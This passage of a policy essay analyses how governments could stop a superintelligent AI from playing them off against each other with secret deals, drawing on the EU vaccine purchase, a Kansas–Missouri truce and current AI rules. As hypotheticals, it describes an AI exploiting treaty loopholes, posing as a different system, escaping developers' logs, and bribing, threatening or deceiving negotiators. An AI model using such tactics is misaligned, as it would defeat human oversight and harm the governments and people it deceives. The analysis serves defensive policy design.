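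Tuohey, a critic of the truce, pointed out this loophole in 2019, as he recalls in *The Border War Truce's Predictable (and Predicted) Problem*. A superintelligent AI could search an agreement for such gaps far more thoroughly than a company's lawyers can. If governments banned only AI-owned data centres, for example, the AI might offer to run one that a human owned on paper.

### Europe's vaccine purchase

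In June 2020, the members of the European Union agreed to let the European Commission buy COVID-19 vaccines for all of them and promised not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturers. The Commission made down payments from a common fund of about €2.7 billion, and countries could claim doses in proportion to their population. A country that disliked a contract had five working days to opt out. Officials from seven countries joined the negotiating team, and every EU country was represented on the board that supervised it.

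Germany did not fully keep the promise. In September 2020, it arranged to buy 30 million extra doses from the German company BioNTech, with which the Commission was also negotiating. In January 2021, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, insisted that the ban on parallel talks was legally binding, but Germany faced no penalty. Hungary bought Russian and Chinese vaccines without breaking the rule, because the Commission was not buying from their makers.

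Despite this, the arrangement largely held, even when the EU's vaccinations fell well behind those in Britain and the United States in early 2021. Most countries would have gained little by leaving. Vaccines were scarce, and a manufacturer had good reason not to favor a country that wanted a few million doses if doing so would upset the EU, which wanted hundreds of millions.

The EU also seems to have got a good price. In December 2020, a Belgian minister briefly posted the confidential prices online, showing that the EU was paying €12 for a dose of the BioNTech vaccine. The United States had agreed to pay $19.50, or about €16. The EU's size was probably only part of the reason, since European public money had also helped to develop the vaccine.

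### Why some agreements lasted

In the agreements that broke, the partners knew what was happening but could do little about it, so secrecy was not the main problem. Kansas passed its stadium plan in public, and Russia left the war openly. The successful agreements held without heavy penalties, as neither employers nor EU members faced much punishment for a breach.

How much a party could gain by leaving mattered more. A worker covered by a union contract gets its benefits without making a side deal, and an EU country that left the joint purchase would have had to find its own supply. But Kansas could win a football team while Missouri kept its promise. An AI able to offer one government a decisive military lead would create a much stronger temptation, and the EU's experience is weak evidence of how governments would respond to it.

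The EU's agreement was also harder to get around than the truce because of what it prohibited. The truce prohibited one kind of subsidy, so Kansas could offer another. The EU prohibited separate talks with particular suppliers about their vaccines, whatever the terms. A rule against any separate dealing with a particular AI would have the same advantage. But Hungary could still buy from other suppliers, and an AI might get around such a rule by having a copy of itself pose as a different system.

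An agreement also needs to bind everyone who can make a deal. A union contract binds the whole company, but the truce left out cities and counties, and half of it depended on an order that a governor could withdraw. An agreement on bargaining with an AI would have similar gaps if it left out companies, regional governments and armed forces that could deal with the AI without asking their national government.

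### What current AI rules would do

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, a group of large economies, which might close some of these gaps. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. Burnham hopes to reach agreement at a summit in Manchester on November 27–28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

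In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty on superintelligence, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips, limit the size of training runs and ban some research. Coalition members would keep access to existing AI applications.

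Some reporting duties are already law. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A New York law from the same year gives them 72 hours.

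The table shows how each would apply if an AI made a government a secret offer.

| | Would it reveal the offer? | Would it forbid accepting? | Would it compensate a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manchester Compact** | only if a developer noticed and reported it | probably, if humans would lose control | no |
| **Draft superintelligence treaty** | no, but it might reveal the chips involved | yes, if the deal needed banned training or research | only through access to existing AI |
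| **EU and state reporting laws** | only if it counted as an incident | no | no |

All the reporting duties apply to developers, but only the government that receives an offer is certain to know about it. Developers could still detect many offers from an AI running on their own computers, because they can log what it writes. They would have no such logs for a copy that had escaped, like Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

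California's law comes closest to the problem. The incidents it covers include those in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls and so makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI that secretly contacted a foreign government would probably qualify. However, California keeps incident reports confidential apart from anonymous summaries, so the AI's other targets might never hear of it. A rule designed to prevent side deals would require officials to tell all the other governments in the agreement about every offer they received from an AI.

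The compact's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. A government that accepted this principle could hardly permit data centres that no human could switch off, as in the opening example. But the principle might not stop a government from accepting a weapon design from an AI that seemed to be under control. Britain has not proposed penalties for breaking the compact.

It is also unclear who would join the compact. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Without the United States, the compact would leave out the country with most of the leading AI companies. The compact may also come too late. Burnham has said that the world can't wait for the 2027 summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham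 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The draft treaty faces even more resistance, and according to its own text, the political will for it does not yet exist.

None of these measures would pay a government for turning an AI down. An AI could easily exhaust a fund that did, because it loses nothing on offers that governments refuse. If fifty governments each refused a deal worth 5, the fund would owe them 250. Sharing technology among the members would be cheaper, since fifty governments can use the same software or vaccine design for little more than the cost of developing it once. Britain is offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which could help them detect a dangerous system but would not replace what that system had offered them.

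### Who may negotiate

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can bind a state to a treaty because of their office, while other officials generally need written authority. A state can also reject a treaty if another negotiating state bribed its representative. But these rules apply only to treaties between states. An AI is not a state, so its agreement with a foreign minister would not be a treaty, and the bribery rule would not cover it.

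AI companies have no authority to negotiate for their countries, but they may be the first with a chance to bargain with the AI. A developer can talk to its model before anyone else, prevent others from doing so and train the model to refuse all deals. But the developer can promise only what it controls, so it cannot guarantee that a government will leave the AI alone or that people in the distant future will share their resources with the AI. A government that took the danger seriously would probably also object to a private company negotiating with a hostile AI.

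A government with full legal authority may still give away what belongs to someone else. Officials in Olathe, Kansas, where the Kansas City Chiefs will have their headquarters, negotiated with the team for two years under a nondisclosure agreement. Wyandotte County, where the stadium will be built, learned of the deal only days before the state finalised it. According to HPPR's *Wyandotte County, KS, looks for leverage in Chiefs stadium deal* (2026), the county then had 60 days to decide on its own contribution. Its commissioners voted seven to three to approve $450 million. One commissioner voted yes partly because the state could otherwise have imposed worse terms.

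The county sued the state in October 2026 and settled a month later. KMUW's *Wyandotte County gives tax money to Chiefs stadium* (2026) reports that the county's mayor got a seat on the 11-member board that will oversee the stadium, and that the state removed a historic site from the area whose taxes help pay for the project. The county won these gains only after the state had committed itself to the team. People affected by a government's deal with an AI might not get a chance to reopen it.

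Nobody has authority to negotiate for humanity. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, so many governments have no seat of their own, and an AI that needed only one country to host it could approach one of them. Nearly every government belongs to the United Nations, but the General Assembly generally cannot bind member states, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto the Council's decisions.

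In 1989, several organisations of researchers searching for extraterrestrial life endorsed a declaration asking that nobody answer a signal from another civilisation before international consultations had taken place. The declaration was voluntary, and it would be much harder to avoid answering an AI, which could contact thousands of officials directly. But governments could adopt the same rule for offers from an AI without first agreeing on who should speak for them.

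### The case against a single human negotiator

A single negotiator would prevent an AI from playing governments off against one another, but the AI would then need to corrupt or deceive only that negotiator. Suppose it has a 10% chance of doing so with any given negotiator, independently of the others. The table shows how often it would get its way.

| Whose consent the AI needs | Chance that it succeeds |
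|---|---|
| **Any one of fifty governments** | 99.5% |
| **One negotiator with full authority** | 10% |
| **Any two of three governments** | 2.8% |
| **All three governments** | 0.1% |

One negotiator is much safer than fifty governments when any one of them can let the AI in. But if the AI would otherwise need two of three governments to agree, giving one person full authority makes its task easier. The figures for cases where more than one government must agree are probably too optimistic, because an argument that deceived one might well deceive the others.

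The negotiator would also be cheap to bribe. In the model of three governments, the governments lose 30 in total from the data centres. If the negotiator personally loses only 0.1, a bribe slightly above that would be enough, unless the negotiator feared punishment. An AI could also threaten the negotiator or the negotiator's family, which would be harder to do with dozens of governments at once.

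A negotiator might favor some members over others even if the AI does nothing to encourage it. In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), the US Supreme Court considered a railway union that excluded Black workers but was the exclusive representative of all the firemen, including the Black ones. The union had used this position to negotiate rules that pushed Black firemen out of their jobs. The Court ruled that a union with exclusive rights must represent all the workers fairly. If governments gave one country or official the sole right to deal with an AI, they would need to place a similar duty on that negotiator and have someone enforce it. Otherwise, the negotiator could keep the AI's best offers for its own side and become more powerful than the governments it was supposed to represent.

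Supervision can fail even in a well-designed system. The EU's largest vaccine contract, signed in 2021, covered up to 1.8 billion doses. Von der Leyen herself took part in preliminary talks about it, and the EU's auditors later reported that the Commission gave them no records of those talks. In 2025, an EU court ruled that the Commission had not properly justified its refusal to release text messages between her and the head of Pfizer, BioNTech's partner. The case was about access to records, and the court made no finding of bribery. But the team of seven countries could not supervise conversations it was not part of, and talks with an AI could be much faster and more numerous.

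The risk would be lower if a team from several governments held the talks, recorded every message and could only recommend a deal for the members to ratify. Ratification would delay the deal, which could be harmful in an emergency but would also give governments time to notice manipulation.

Governments might also want a jointly owned AI to negotiate for them, since a superintelligent opponent might out-negotiate humans. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied how a machine should serve two owners with different goals and beliefs. He proved that the machine must give more weight over time to the owner whose beliefs better predict what it observes, or some other policy would look better to both owners. Suppose governments A and B start with equal weight, and A gives an event an 80% chance of happening while B gives it 40%. If it happens, A gets twice as much weight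 as B. After five such events in a row, A has 97% of the total weight.

Both governments might agree to this at the start, since each expects its own predictions to be better. But it would give the AI they are bargaining with a new way to divide them. If that AI could influence what the joint negotiator observed, it could repeatedly make one government's predictions look right, until the negotiator was working almost entirely for that government.
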